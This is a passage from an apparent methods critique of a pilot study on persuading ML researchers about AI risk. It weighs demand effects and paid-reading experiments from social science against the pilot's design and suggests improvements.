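Time logs reveal a different kind of skipping. A participant who had a 5,000-word transcript open for 40 seconds didn't read it, but one who had it open for 40 minutes may have read it closely or been doing something else. Logs are therefore better for identifying people who didn't read than for confirming that others did, so it makes sense to use them with questions. Both would be easy to add to an online survey. Participants should know about the logs beforehand, which might also encourage them to read.

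### What they say

Participants in the pilot rated the texts before Gates had paid them, and Gates thought they could easily have inferred, well before reaching Gates's own talk, that the survey's authors supported AI safety work. These conditions seem ideal for a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, although Gates replied that participants had criticised the texts freely.

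Readers who comment frankly may still raise their ratings slightly out of politeness. The best evidence of the likely size of this effect comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately told participants what they hoped to find.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) studied about 19,000 online participants across 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. They hinted to some people that they expected high responses and to others that they expected low ones. On average, the two groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations. When they told people that a high or low response would do the researchers a favour, the difference rose to about 0.6.

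Mummolo and Peterson (2019) looked for the same problem in political surveys. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, they repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. Knowing the hypothesis did not change the results. Even offering people extra money to answer as the researchers expected had no consistent effect.

Individual ratings in the pilot had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on the seven-point scale, so the effect of a hint, 0.13 standard deviations, is about 0.14 points, and the effect of an outright request, 0.6 standard deviations, is about 0.66 points. Politeness might explain the second place of Gates's talk if it added half a point, or about 0.45 standard deviations. For that to happen, seeing Gates's name would have to affect readers almost as much as an outright request. That seems unlikely,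 though a smaller boost is quite possible.

The ranking as a whole is even harder to explain by a wish to please. Participants who wanted to please Gates and Burns, and had guessed that they were worried about AI, should have given the highest ratings to the texts that argue most directly for worrying. Instead, participants rated two of those texts, by Cotra and Carlsmith, lowest. If there was a demand effect, it probably made those two texts look more popular than they were.

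These experiments may not carry over to ML researchers. Most of the participants were strangers to the experimenters and answered anonymously, while the pilot's readers were exchanging emails with Gates and worked in a field where people meet again. At least one told Gates that they had chatted about the survey at NeurIPS. Gates also hadn't yet paid the readers, but this is less worrying than it sounds. Many people in the demand experiments came from an online marketplace where workers are also paid afterwards and an employer can reject their work, yet they mostly ignored the hints.

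Demand effects are a bigger concern in Gates's interviews, which were live conversations. Gates thought people's relationship with the interviewer strongly influenced how open they were to discussion, separately from how persuasive the arguments were, and compared this to therapy. Gates also thought coming across as noticeably friendly had helped. Friendliness probably does get people to consider an unfamiliar argument, but it also makes it awkward for them to report months later that the conversation had no effect.

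When about half of people say yes to a question, 0.13 standard deviations is about 6 percentage points, and 0.6 is about 30. A mild wish to please would therefore make little difference to the 51% who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but if the interviewees took the follow-up email as a request for good news, the true share could be far lower. The 15% who reported doing something new at work may also be too high, though Gates could have checked some of those answers by asking what they had done.

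A repeat of the pilot could measure demand effects by telling half its readers that the authors expected them to like the texts, and the other half that the authors expected them not to. But it would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. With a few dozen readers, it is more realistic to try to prevent demand effects than to measure them. The organisers could pay before asking for ratings, have someone unconnected with AI safety send the invitations, and keep the answers anonymous. Some people would take the money and never send their ratings, so paying half in advance might be a reasonable compromise.

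### Paying people to follow unfamiliar news

Political scientists and economists have paid people to take in news they would not have chosen, in experiments much larger than the pilot. For *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers in the United States. In September 2020 they offered a randomly chosen group of these viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. The group saw a month of coverage with different facts and priorities from those of Fox News, which is strongly conservative. The researchers quizzed them on the broadcasts to check that they were watching.

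The paid viewers' views shifted, even though most were committed conservatives. They were 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. But most went back to Fox News when the payments stopped, and the effects had largely faded by a later survey.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) found longer-lasting effects. Chen and Yang followed roughly 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free tools to bypass China's internet censorship. Free access alone did very little. Nearly half the students offered it never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites.

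Another group also received quizzes for a few months, with rewards for correct answers, which they could find in blocked foreign news. These students began reading such news and kept reading it after the rewards ended. Their knowledge, political attitudes and plans also changed, and the changes lasted. Many had apparently underestimated how much they would value the news until the rewards led them to try it.

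The two experiments suggest that paid reading may have a lasting effect if it starts a habit, and may fade if people return to their usual sources. Both involved far more exposure than the AI studies did. A Fox News viewer who completed the full seven hours a week watched about 28 hours of CNN, eight times as long as the pilot's assigned reading and several hundred times the few minutes Field asked for. The two experiments are therefore not evidence that one essay would change a researcher's mind. The pilot's readers might have gone on to read more about alignment, as the Beijing students did with foreign news, but Gates and Burns have published no follow-up that would show whether they did.

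The comparison between the two groups of students is the most relevant result for outreach. Posting an essay online is like giving researchers free access, while paying them to read it is like adding the quizzes. A paid-reading experiment estimates what happens when people are induced to read, which can be very different from what happens when they choose for themselves. Suppose an experiment finds that an essay raises concern by 0.5 points among paid readers. An organiser then emails it to 1,000 researchers without payment, and 20 read it. Even if those 20 react as the paid readers did, average concern across the list rises by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 points. If they opened it because they were already worried, the rise may be even smaller.

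The estimate from paid readers suits someone who can also induce people to read, such as a lecturer who sets the essay for a course. It leaves out what matters most to someone planning a newsletter, which is how many people will open it. In *Persuading the Enemy*, a study of partisan media, de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019) used a design that can measure both how many people choose a source and how it affects them. They asked people which source they would prefer, then randomly let some choose for themselves and assigned a source to the rest. Applied to AI risk, this design would show how many researchers pick Carlsmith's talk when they could watch something else, and whether the talk has a different effect on those who wouldn't have picked it.
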